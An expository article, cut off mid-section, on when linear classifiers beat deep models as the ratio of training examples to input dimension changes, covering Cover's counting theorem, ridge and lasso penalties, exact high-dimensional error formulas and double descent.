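# Linear or deep classifiers: which wins as training examples grow relative to input dimension

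## The question and the quantities it depends on

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements to sort objects into classes, such as tumours into types or emails into spam and the rest. In supervised learning, a program works out the rule from training examples, which are objects whose class is already known. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. A deep model, a neural network with one or more trained hidden layers between its inputs and output, can represent far more complicated rules. According to a common rule of thumb, older methods do better when data are scarce and deep learning does better when data are plentiful. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) connects this rule with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng.

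Whether training examples are scarce depends on how many measurements each one comes with. Suppose a hospital has tissue samples from 100 patients, half with one diagnosis and half with another, and has measured the activity of 10,000 genes in each sample. The number of training examples, n, is 100, and the number of input variables, d, is 10,000, so n/d, the number of examples per input variable, is 0.01. Statisticians call such data wide because the table has many more columns than rows. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, has a chapter on wide data. By contrast, a bank with 100,000 past loans and 20 facts about each borrower has an n/d of 5,000.

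In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues measured the activity of 6,817 genes in 38 bone marrow samples from patients with acute lymphoblastic or acute myeloid leukaemia, so n/d was about 0.006. They kept the 50 genes that correlated best with the diagnosis. To classify a new sample, they subtracted the midpoint between each gene's averages in the two diseases from its activity, multiplied the difference by a weight, and added up the 50 results. The sign of the sum gave the diagnosis, so the classifier is linear. On 34 new samples, some of them from blood instead of marrow, it made a confident diagnosis for 29, all of them correct. Rules using 10 to 200 genes were just as accurate.

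The same team then tried to predict which of 15 adults with the myeloid disease would respond to chemotherapy. This time rules with 10 to 50 genes did poorly, perhaps because there were too few patients or because the genes carried little information about the outcome. Evidently, a small n/d does not by itself determine how well a linear classifier will do.

The kernel method falls between the linear classifier and the deep model. It applies a linear classifier to a fixed nonlinear expansion of the inputs. For example, the expansion might add the square of every gene's activity and the product of every pair to each patient's record. A linear rule on the longer record then draws a curved boundary in the original one. With 10,000 genes, that rule has 50,015,001 weights, counting the constant. The hidden layers of a deep model also expand the inputs, but training adjusts the expansion to the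 task.

A learning curve plots a method's test accuracy or error against the number of training examples. The crossover point is the number of examples at which the more complex of two models starts to beat the simpler one. Curves can also cross in the opposite direction. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that on PCam, a collection of tissue images, the network DenseNet121 scored significantly higher than the smaller MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples and significantly lower with 240.

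Because learning curves can cross, a ranking of methods at one n is weak evidence about their ranking at another. This also makes successive halving less reliable, a popular shortcut in which an analyst trains many candidates on a small sample, drops the weaker ones and trains the survivors on more data. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, successive halving almost always found the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely cross, but it did much worse on five whose curves often cross.

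### Where test error comes from

Even the best classifier that could be built from the true distribution of the data would make mistakes, because two patients with identical gene activity can have different diseases. The error of this classifier is the oracle error. Bias is the gap between the oracle error and the error of the best rule in the model class, such as the best linear rule. Variance is the additional error from estimating that best rule from n examples, since a different set of 100 patients would have produced different weights.

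These parts can produce a crossover, as in this invented example. The oracle error is 10%. A linear classifier adds 4 percentage points of bias and 400/n points of variance, while a deep model adds no bias and 1,600/n points of variance. With 100 training examples, the linear classifier errs on 18% of new patients and the deep model on 26%. With 1,000, the error rates are 14.4% and 11.6%. The error curves cross at 300 examples. If the linear classifier's bias were half as large, they would cross at 600. If the true boundary were flat, the linear classifier would have no bias and the curves would never cross.

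The ratio n/d affects a linear rule's error through the variance. The rule has one weight per input, and each example gives one noisy equation about those weights. In linear regression with inputs of similar scale, estimating a single weight adds roughly 1/n (in units of the noise variance) to the squared prediction error. Estimating d weights adds d/n, so the typical error scales as √(d/n). Thompson and colleagues give this rate for least squares, which picks the weights that minimise squared error, with no penalty. The rate holds when n is well above d, but near n = d the error of an unpenalised fit rises to a sharp peak. James and colleagues note in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* that least squares has low bias if the true relationship is close to linear, but tends to have low variance only if n is much larger than d.

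Thompson and colleagues also ran a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 inputs affected the outcome. Least squares on those ten inputs needed 15 examples to reach the accuracy that least squares on all 1,000 reached with 1,500, which is 1.5 examples per fitted weight in both cases. A model with nine of the right inputs and one wrong one improved quickly and then stalled, because more data can't make up for a missing input. These were regressions, where the outcome is a number, but the ratio of examples to weights matters in the same way for classifiers.

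Theorists also use a benchmark called the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error that any method can reach from n training examples under the assumed model of how the data are generated. It cannot be lower than the oracle error, because the oracle has nothing left to estimate. The gap between a linear classifier's error and the Bayes-optimal error is the most that any other method could improve on the linear classifier.

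### How much a linear classifier can fit

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a data set a linear rule can reproduce. The result is usually dated to his 1965 journal article, but it already appears in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credits several others who had found versions of it.

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign one of two labels to each of n points with d coordinates. A labelling is linearly separable if some linear rule reproduces it without error. The count of separable labellings assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution satisfy this with probability one. The count also assumes a threshold of zero, and a free threshold acts as one extra input.

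Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(n, d) be the number of separable labellings and add one new point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new set in at least one way, because the separating plane has the new point on one side or the other. It extends in both ways if some separating plane passes exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and unrolling this gives

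C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The fraction of the 2ⁿ labellings that are separable equals the probability that n−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d−1 heads. If n is at most d, this probability is 1, so every labelling is separable. If n = 2d, it is one half, because 2d−1 tosses give either at most d−1 heads or at most d−1 tails, and the two are equally likely.

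With 40 genes in general position, a linear rule could reproduce about 2% of all possible labellings of the hospital's 100 patients. The share is half with 50 genes, about 98% with 60, and all of them with 100. The hospital's data include 10,000 genes, so a linear classifier will reproduce its diagnoses perfectly, and would do so equally well if they were shuffled at random among the patients.

Real labels are not random, which makes separation easier still. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studied logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its weighted sum into a probability. It proved that, for Gaussian inputs, separability has a sharp threshold in d/n. The threshold equals Cover's one half when the labels are balanced and unrelated to the inputs, and it drops as the inputs become more informative or one class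 becomes more common. If 90% of examples belong to one class and the inputs are irrelevant, the threshold is 0.255, so the data stay separable up to about four examples per input dimension instead of two. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) recounts a 1985 conjecture by Bruckstein and Cover that Cover's formula is a lower bound on the probability of separation in general. When the data are separable, unpenalised logistic regression has no solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating classifier always improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit.

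A perfect fit to the training data also does not settle how to classify the next patient. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one separating plane puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With random labels and n below d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For large d, the ambiguous share stays near 100% up to n = 2d and then falls only as d/(n−d), so it is still half at n = 3d. Cover's analysis does not account for clustering of the classes or for a training procedure's tendency to place the plane midway between them.

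Suppose a hospital has 100 training cases and many more measurements than that for each patient. For any new patient, two linear rules that are both right about all 100 cases can give opposite diagnoses. The training data don't determine which is correct, so the diagnosis depends on the method's prior, its built-in preference among rules that fit equally well. A deep model can also fit the 100 cases perfectly, so its extra flexibility doesn't improve the fit. The linear and deep models differ in which perfect rule their training finds, and the better model is the one whose prior happens to suit the disease. A linear classifier starts making mistakes on its own training examples only when their number, n, grows to several times the input dimension, d. From then on, a more flexible model can offer a better fit as well as a different prior.

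### Ridge, lasso and cross-validation

With linear classifiers the usual way to state a prior is regularisation, a penalty that holds weights down in training. Code the two diagnoses as +1 and −1, write yᵢ for patient i's code, xᵢ for the patient's gene readings and w for the weights. Ridge (also called L2) regularisation chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso (L1) charges for absolute size instead:

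Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Ridge shrinks all the weights but sets practically none to zero, because its penalty on a tiny weight is even tinier. It suits a disease in which thousands of genes each matter slightly. The lasso's penalty per unit of weight stays the same down to zero, so a gene keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty, and many weights end up at exactly zero. This suits a disease in which a few genes matter a lot. Both penalties also work with logistic regression, where they keep the weights from growing without limit.

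Both penalties deliberately add bias to reduce variance by a larger amount. In 1961 the James–Stein theorem showed that shrinking several estimates together gives a lower total squared error than the standard unshrunk estimates. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, describes this result as a rude shock to statisticians of the time, and shrinkage as a necessity in today's high-dimensional problems. If only s inputs matter, the lasso's error scales as √(s log d / n) instead of √(d/n). With ten relevant genes at the hospital, that is about 0.96 instead of 10, ignoring constants. In the simulation with 10 useful inputs out of 1,000, the lasso needed 175 examples, while unpenalised least squares needed 1,500.

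One might instead search for the best small set of genes directly. *Ch6 Model Selection*, a set of lecture slides, warns that a larger search is more likely to find models that look good on the training data but predict nothing. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten genes from 10,000. If 100 patients had purely random diagnoses, Cover's formula implies that about 8 × 10¹⁵ of those sets would, on average, separate the two groups perfectly.

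Analysts choose λ by cross-validation. They split the 100 patients into, for example, ten groups of ten, train on nine groups with a given λ, and count the mistakes on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested every group, do the same for a range of values of λ, and keep the value with the fewest mistakes. Golub and colleagues checked their rule by withholding one patient at a time, the extreme version of this procedure. In each round, analysts must redo any step that uses the diagnoses, such as picking the 50 best genes, without the withheld patients. Otherwise those patients will have influenced the rule they are supposed to test. The chosen λ may have made the fewest mistakes partly by luck, so its error rate is slightly too low, and a final estimate needs patients who weren't used to choose λ.

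### Effective dimension

The number of columns in a table can greatly overstate how much the data vary. Suppose each of the 10,000 gene readings is a fixed mixture of two quantities, the share of immune cells in the sample and the rate at which its cells divide. The patients' data then lie on a two-dimensional plane in the 10,000-dimensional space. The effective dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary, is 2, so the hospital has 50 examples per direction, compared with 0.01 per gene.

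Any three patients are linearly dependent here, so the points are not in general position and a linear rule can no longer fit every labelling. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that when points lie in general position within an s-dimensional subspace, the number of separable labellings is C(n, s), whatever d is. For the 100 patients, that is 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so a linear rule that got every diagnosis right would now be strong evidence of a real pattern.

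The two also treat sparse data, where each point combines at most s building blocks from a larger set and different points may use different ones. Here too, s rather than d governs the number of labellings a linear rule can produce. In the smallest case, the points lie on the two axes of a plane, and a linear rule with its threshold at zero can produce only 4 labellings however many points there are, compared with 2n for n points in general position.

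Measurement noise adds a little variation in every direction, so the effective dimension of real data is a matter of degree. Ridge regression gives one way to count it. If aⱼ is the sum of squares of the data along their jth principal direction and λ is the ridge penalty, the fit behaves as though it had Σⱼ aⱼ/(aⱼ+λ) free weights. This sum is called the effective number of parameters. With two directions at a = 1,000, 98 noise directions at a = 1, and λ = 100, it is about 2.8.

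This makes n/d a rough guide, and in some fields a misleading one. Doubling the resolution of a set of photographs in both directions quadruples d and cuts n/d to a quarter, though the pictures show almost the same content. Researchers still report n and d because they are easy to look up, while the effective dimension takes some work to estimate and varies with the method used.

### What would count as an answer

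Whether a linear or deep classifier wins depends on the ratio of training examples to input dimensions, n/d, and on the kind of data, and a fair comparison requires both models to be properly tuned. Tuning matters most when the data have more features than examples. With 100 patients and 10,000 genes, for example, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, so beating it doesn't show that a deep network is better than a well-tuned linear model. The network should instead be compared with ridge or the lasso, using a cross-validated λ, and its own settings should be tuned just as carefully. Pretrained models need separate treatment because they have also learned from data that n doesn't include.

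The comparison also has to be precise enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. Accuracy measured on 100 test patients has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between many competing methods. Averaging over repeated cross-validation splits helps, but *Crossing the Validation Crisis* found that on a data set of fixed size, adding splits raises the chance of recovering the true ranking only up to a limit below 100%. A single small data set can therefore rarely settle which of two well-tuned models is better, and most of the useful evidence comes from many data sets or from one large data set sampled at several smaller sizes.

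## Exact results for regularised linear classifiers

In a few simple models of how data is generated, theorists can calculate exactly both the Bayes-optimal error and the error of a linear classifier at any penalty strength. The gap between the two is the most a deep model could improve on the linear classifier. For most real data, nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal error because nobody knows the process that generated the data.

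The calculations simplify when n and d are both large, so theorists let the two grow together while n/d stays fixed. For example, they might go from 100 patients with 10,000 genes to 1,000 patients with 100,000 genes. As n and d grow, random differences between training sets average out, and the test error converges to a value that depends on n/d. Classical statistics instead keeps d fixed while n grows, so the variance of every reasonable method eventually disappears and the approach can't rank methods at n/d = 0.01.

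### Averaging two clusters

Suppose that the patients with each diagnosis form a cluster. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two diagnoses, which are equally common, and let a patient's readings be

x = yμ + z,

where μ is a list of d numbers and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1, independent from gene to gene. One cluster has its centre at μ and the other at −μ. The length of μ, written ‖μ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how far apart the clusters are. If ‖μ‖ = 2 and the difference is spread evenly over 10,000 genes, each gene's average is 0.02 standard deviations above zero in one disease and 0.02 below in the other. A diagnosis from one gene alone would be wrong 49.2% of the time.

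The oracle classifier uses the true μ and predicts the sign of μ·x. For a patient with y = +1, μ·x has mean ‖μ‖² and standard deviation ‖μ‖, so its sign is wrong with probability Q(‖μ‖), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the oracle error is 2.3%.

A real classifier has to estimate μ from the training examples. Multiplying a patient's readings by the diagnosis gives yx = μ + yz, and yz has the same distribution as z. Every training example, whatever its class, therefore provides one noisy copy of μ, and the obvious estimate is the average of these copies:

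ŵ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = μ + g/√n,

where g is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The classifier diagnoses a new patient by the sign of ŵ·x.

For a new patient with y = +1, ŵ·x = ŵ·μ + ŵ·z. The second term is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖ŵ‖, so the diagnosis is wrong with probability Q(ŵ·μ / ‖ŵ‖). By symmetry, the same holds for y = −1. The two quantities in this expression are

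ŵ·μ = ‖μ‖² + μ·g/√n,

‖ŵ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·g/√n + ‖g‖²/n.

The product μ·g is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖μ‖, so the terms that divide it by √n vanish as n grows. The sum ‖g‖² adds up d squares that average 1, so it is close to d. This leaves

error = Q( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) ).

The only difference from the oracle is the term d/n, which is the total squared error from estimating d weights, each off by about 1/√n.

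With ‖μ‖ = 2, the error is 34.7% for the hospital's 100 patients and 10,000 genes. It falls to 14.3% with 1,000 patients (n/d = 0.1), 3.7% with 10,000, and 2.4% with 100,000, almost the oracle's 2.3%. The formula is already accurate for 100 patients, since the error typically differs by less than one percentage point between sets of 100.

Training on 100 patients is still of some use, even though each true weight is 0.02 and its estimate is typically off by 0.1, five times as much. When the classifier adds up 10,000 terms, the estimation errors largely cancel because their signs are random, while the small true weights all contribute in the right direction.

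A deep model could not improve on the 34.7% if every direction of μ is equally plausible beforehand, with a Gaussian prior of variance s² on each entry. Given the training data, Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian distribution for μ, centred on ŵ times ns²/(1 + ns²), with the same spread in every direction. A new patient's readings are therefore centred on either a positive multiple of ŵ or its negative, depending on the diagnosis, and the more probable diagnosis is the one with the nearer centre. The sign of ŵ·x gives this diagnosis, so classifying with the average ŵ reaches the Bayes-optimal error for any n and d. The 32-point gap between this error and the oracle's is due entirely to the shortage of patients. Without more patients, only a better prior, such as the knowledge that few genes matter, could reduce it.

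### The average as an infinite ridge penalty

Averaging looks cruder than ridge regression, but it is what ridge turns into as λ grows without limit. When λ is huge, the weights are tiny and so is every w·xᵢ, which makes (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² approximately 1 − 2yᵢ(w·xᵢ). The quantity to minimise becomes

n − 2w·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ + λ‖w‖²,

and its minimum is at w = (1/λ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = (n/λ)ŵ. The factor n/λ makes the weights small but doesn't change the sign of any weighted sum, so the diagnoses are exactly those of the average.

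*High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) starts from the exact ridge solution, which in the notation used here is w = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ describes how the inputs vary together, and inverting it corrects the average for their correlations and unequal spreads. When λ is large, this correction becomes negligible and the solution again reduces to the average. Logistic regression with a large ridge penalty also gives the average, because the logistic loss is nearly linear close to zero.

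A ridge penalty therefore controls how strongly a classifier corrects for correlations in the training data. In the two-cluster model the noise is uncorrelated, so any noise correlations in the training data arise by chance and it is best not to correct for them.

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) proved exact formulas for the error in this model at any penalty in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*. The formulas cover the squared loss, the logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin. With two clusters of equal size, the error fell as the penalty rose and approached the Bayes-optimal error as the penalty went to infinity, at every n/d and for all three losses. Simulations with 1,000 inputs matched the formulas closely.

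### When the best penalty is finite

The result for equal clusters did not hold when Mignacco and colleagues put 20% of the examples in one cluster and 80% in the other. The best penalty was then finite, and even the best-tuned classifier's error stayed above the Bayes-optimal error. An infinite penalty was the worst choice because it made the classifier assign every example to the larger cluster.

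The problem comes from the threshold, which ridge does not penalise. When a large λ shrinks the weights almost to zero, the classifier fits the training data best by always leaning towards the more common class. Suppose the hospital has 51 patients with one diagnosis and 49 with the other. With the squared loss, the threshold term settles at the average label, 0.02. The weighted sum for a typical new patient is about 1,000/λ in size, so once λ is far above 50,000 the threshold term decides almost every diagnosis and the error approaches 50%. The weights themselves are still good, as Mignacco and colleagues showed that the plain average, with its threshold tuned separately, also reaches the Bayes-optimal error for unequal clusters.

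Even a population split exactly in half rarely gives an even sample, so finite training sets behave as if drawn from slightly unequal clusters. In their simulations, the error in the balanced case always rose to a plateau once λ became large enough. They therefore recommend choosing λ by cross-validation or a similar method, even where the theoretical optimum is infinite.

Outliers are another reason for a finite penalty. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies data in which each point has its own randomly drawn noise level, so a few points land extremely far from their cluster's centre. Its formulas come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not a rigorous proof, but they agreed with simulations with 1,000 inputs. The best penalty was finite even for two clusters of equal size, and it changed with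 n/d. As the tails of the distribution became more Gaussian, the best penalty grew without limit, in line with the earlier result.

If one patient at the hospital has noise with ten times the usual standard deviation, the squared length of that patient's readings is about 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. Averaging weights all patients equally, so this patient doubles the noise term d/n from 100 to about 200 and raises the error from 34.7% to about 39%. In wide data, ridge gives each patient a weight of roughly 1/(‖xᵢ‖² + λ). With a small λ, the outlier gets a hundredth of the usual weight, and the error stays near 35%.

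Classifiers with no penalty, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, have a different weakness. This machine picks the separating plane farthest from the nearest training examples, so distant outliers barely affect it, but outliers between the classes can determine where the plane goes. Nakayama (2026), in *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, kept n fixed while d grew and placed m outliers in one class, all at the same squared distance D from the midpoint between the classes, where D includes their noise. If the class centres are a squared distance Δ apart, the genuine members of that class lose all influence on the rule once m exceeds 4D/Δ. In the hospital example D is at least 10,000 and Δ is 16, so this would take more than 2,500 outliers. It is a danger only when the classes are far apart compared with the noise.

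Correlated inputs can reverse the advice. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, compared data with noise of similar size in all directions to data with much more noise in one direction. The average is best in the first case, but in the second a classifier with no penalty can beat every penalised one.

Suppose that the amount of tissue in a sample shifts many of the genes the hospital measures together, so that one direction has a noise variance of 1,000 and carries no information about the diagnosis. The average gives that direction a weight of about 3 by chance. Large variations among new patients magnify the effect of this weight, and the error rises to about 48%. Least squares without a penalty cuts the weight by a factor of about 11 because the direction varies strongly across the 100 patients, and its error is typically below 40%.

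Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived the limiting error of regularised discriminant analysis, a linear classifier that adds a ridge penalty to the estimated correlations. Their result holds for almost any pattern of correlation, assuming that every input has a small random effect. They compared two correlation patterns with the same oracle error of 1%, one resembling a balanced family tree and the other with a smoothly spreading range of variances. The second was much harder to learn, although a standard measure of how unequal the variances are gave similar values for both. A linear classifier can therefore have very different errors on two wide data sets with the same n, d and oracle error, and its penalty has to be tuned separately for each.

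### When a linear rule sets the labels

In the two-cluster model, the distribution of a patient's readings depends on the diagnosis. Theorists also study the reverse, where the readings x are drawn first, as pure Gaussian noise, and the label is the sign of w*·x for some unknown weights w*. This is much harder to learn when n is small, because the inputs contain no clusters and each patient's label gives only one yes-or-no fact about 10,000 unknown weights.

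A linear classifier with weights w makes a mistake here when a new point falls between its own plane and the true one, so its error rate is the angle between w and w* divided by 180 degrees. The average of yᵢxᵢ still points towards w* in expectation, but at n/d = 0.01 its error is 47.5%, compared with 34.7% for the clusters. The Bayes-optimal error is also about 47.5%. Dobriban and Wager found a similar limit for numerical outcomes. With uncorrelated inputs and more inputs than examples, ridge captures at most a fraction n/d of a strong signal, which is 1% for the hospital.

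With more data, the choice of loss starts to matter. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) calculates the error of ridge, hinge and logistic classifiers in this model, each at its best penalty. Logistic regression was within about 0.001 percentage points of the Bayes-optimal error, the hinge loss was a little worse, and ridge was much worse.

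For large n/d, the Bayes-optimal error is about 0.44 × d/n. Logistic regression and the hinge loss both approach the hard-margin classifier as their penalty goes to zero, and its error is about 0.50 × d/n. Ridge's error is 0.24 × √(d/n), even with the best penalty. At 100 examples per input dimension, these errors are 0.44%, 0.50% and 2.4%, and the plain average, which is optimal for clusters, has an error of 4%. With ten times as many examples, the first two errors fall by a factor of ten and ridge's by a factor of about three.

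Ridge falls behind because the squared loss penalises examples that are classified correctly by a wide margin. If a patient's label is +1 and the weighted sum is 3, the squared loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, although the diagnosis is correct. Least squares shifts its plane to reduce such losses, and even with unlimited data 36% of the variation in the labels remains as apparent noise. For examples far on the correct side of the boundary, the logistic loss is nearly zero and the hinge loss is exactly zero, so the fit depends mostly on examples near the boundary, which give the most information about where it lies.

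For two clusters, the ranking is reversed. Mai and Liao proved that the squared loss with a tuned penalty has the lowest error in a broad family of smooth convex losses, whatever the number of examples. Since nobody knows in advance which model real data resemble more, a fair linear baseline should include both ridge and logistic regression.

The linear-rule model also shows how pessimistic general guarantees can be. Standard learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error for all weight vectors at once, and for this problem the bound shrinks only as √(d/n). A calculation from statistical physics suggests that some weight vectors have a gap of that order, but tuned logistic regression does not select them, and its error shrinks as d/n. Such a bound can therefore greatly overestimate how many examples a linear classifier needs.

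### The error peak

Near n = d, a linear classifier with little or no penalty can do worse than it did with fewer examples. In the two-cluster model the size of this effect has a simple formula. Let t = ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n), so that the average errs with probability Q(t). Unpenalised least squares, which takes the shortest list of weights when several fit perfectly, errs with probability

Q( t√(1 − n/d) ) if n < d, and Q( t√(1 − d/n) ) if n > d.

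Both square roots are zero at n = d, where the error is Q(0) = 50%. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the errors are:

| n/d | Average (infinite penalty) | Least squares, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 3.0% |

With 10,000 genes, going from 5,000 patients to 9,000 more than doubles the error of unpenalised least squares.

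Fitting d weights to n labels means solving n equations in d unknowns. When n is far below d, many solutions exist, and the minimum-norm solution has small weights. When n is far above d, no exact solution exists, and least squares averages over the conflicts between equations. At n = d there is exactly one solution, and it fits the training labels exactly, including their noise. The training examples hardly vary in some directions, so fitting the labels takes very large weights there, and new examples that differ in those directions get almost random predictions.

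A large enough ridge penalty removes the peak because it discourages very large weights. Mignacco and colleagues found that the peak flattens gradually as λ rises, and that this happens for the hinge and logistic losses too. With those losses, the peak is a kink at the largest n/d where the classes are still linearly separable. That ratio is 2 when the labels are random, as in Cover's formula, and higher when the inputs are informative. A very small penalty doesn't remove the peak, which still appeared in Mignacco and colleagues' curves with λ = 10⁻⁷ and in those of Adomaityte and colleagues with λ = 10⁻⁵. Physicists described such peaks in the 1990s, and researchers now call the pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again. They have seen similar behaviour in deep networks.

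The peak can mislead a comparison of linear and deep classifiers. At n = d, a network with a 10% error would beat unpenalised least squares by 40 points on these data but lose to tuned ridge by about 6. This problem disappears in very wide data. At n/d = 0.01 the two columns of the table are almost equal, because the patients' readings are nearly perpendicular to each other and of nearly equal length, so each patient gets about the same weight whatever the penalty.

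### Lasso against ridge

Ridge gives the same diagnoses if the data are rotated, so that each gene is replaced by a mixture of genes. It therefore can't benefit when only a few of the original genes matter, because that pattern is no longer visible after a rotation. The lasso can benefit because it depends on the original inputs. In 2004 Andrew Ng proved a general version of this contrast. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method whose predictions don't change under rotation, the number of examples needed grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

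The logarithm comes from the size of the largest of many chance results. In the two-cluster example with ‖μ‖ = 2, if only ten of the 10,000 genes carry the difference, and carry it equally, each of those ten has an average of 0.63 or −0.63 and the rest have an average of zero. After training on n patients, the average of yᵢxᵢ for an irrelevant gene is noise with standard deviation 1/√n. The largest of 10,000 such averages is about √(2 ln 10,000)/√n = 4.3/√n, which is 0.43 for 100 patients. A cut-off at 0.43 removes almost all the irrelevant genes and keeps nearly all ten relevant ones.

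The lasso applies a cut-off of this kind. As its penalty falls from a high value, the genes with the largest averages receive weights first. A classifier that has found the right ten genes has n/d = 10 and an error of about 2.4%, compared with 34.7% for the average over all genes. It takes about 46 patients to distinguish the ten genes from the chance results. With a million genes instead of 10,000, it would take about 69, whereas averaging over all the genes would need a hundred times as many patients as before to keep the same error.

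When ‖μ‖ = 2 is spread over all 10,000 genes instead, each true average is 0.02, while chance alone produces values up to 0.43. No cut-off can separate signal from noise, and a lasso that keeps a handful of genes loses nearly all the signal. Dobriban and Wager argue that many practical problems are closer to this case. They cite document classification by word counts, where ridge-type methods work well with far more words than documents, and a 2014 bioinformatics comparison in which ridge did better than the lasso and boosting, which combines many small nonlinear rules.

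Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, calculated exact learning curves for an intermediate case with two clusters, where 10% of the inputs differ between the classes and the rest are irrelevant. They fixed the noise variance of the relevant inputs at 0.1, varied that of the irrelevant ones, and used the best penalty for both the lasso and ridge at each n/d. Once n/d was large enough, the lasso was considerably better if the irrelevant inputs were at least about as noisy as the relevant ones. If they were quieter, the two methods had similar errors. An irrelevant input with noise variance v adds about v²/n to the variance of an averaging classifier's weighted sum, so removing quiet irrelevant inputs helps little.

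The best lasso penalty also varied. With few examples and very noisy irrelevant inputs, a penalty close to zero gave the lowest error. Such a penalty gives the fit with the smallest total absolute weight among those that match the labels exactly.

### Linear boundaries

Loureiro and colleagues also tested their formulas on real images. They used MNIST, which contains 70,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains the same number of images of clothing and accessories. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and clothes from accessories. For each class, they estimated the average image and the correlations between pixels, modelled the class as a Gaussian cluster with those properties, and calculated the learning curve of logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The predictions agreed well with the errors on the real images. The best penalty was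 finite, as in the less idealised theoretical models.

This is good evidence that the formulas describe how linear classifiers behave on some real data, but not that linear classifiers are the best choice for those data. In the models where a linear method matches or nearly matches the Bayes-optimal error, the true boundary is linear, so a deep model has no bias to remove and can only add variance.

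A small change to the two clusters breaks this condition. In another example, Loureiro and colleagues gave the clusters different noise variances, 0.1 and 0.01, and found only that the best ridge penalty became finite. The effect on the true boundary is much larger. With 1,000 inputs, the squared noise adds up to about 100 for a point in the first cluster and about 10 for a point in the second. A rule that compares the sum of the squared inputs with a threshold of 50 would make almost no mistakes, however close the centres are, and a handful of training examples would be enough to set the threshold. A linear classifier can't use this difference in variance, so a simple nonlinear rule would win easily even if n/d were tiny.

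Logistic regression performed very poorly when Aubin and colleagues replaced their linear rule with one in which the label depends on whether the weighted sum falls inside a band. If the band is symmetric around zero, a point and its mirror image always have the same label, so yx averages to zero and logistic regression learns zero weights even with unlimited data. A nonlinear model can learn such a rule, but only if n is large enough for the band to be detectable in the training examples.

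## Why a nonlinear rule looks linear when examples are few

A linear classifier can, unsurprisingly, come close to the Bayes-optimal error when the true boundary is flat, but it can also do so when a deep network sets the labels. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, calculated the Bayes-optimal error for labels set by a random deep network and found that tuned ridge regression reaches it when n grows in proportion to d. This is the strongest theoretical argument for linear models, because no learner, including another deep network, can achieve a lower error.

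### A deep network as the true rule

With one hidden layer, the true rule is

y = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d).

Here x is a patient's list of d readings, k is the number of hidden units (the network's width), wⱼ holds the weights of hidden unit j, and aⱼ is the weight of that unit in the final sum. Each unit applies the same curved function σ, the activation, to its weighted sum of the readings. Deeper networks pass the outputs of each layer to the next. In regression the learner predicts y itself, and in classification only its sign.

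Cui and colleagues drew the inputs and all the weights from Gaussian distributions and used odd activations, which satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z). The width grew in proportion to the input dimension d. With the hospital's 10,000 genes, such a rule might have 10,000 hidden units and about 100 million weights.

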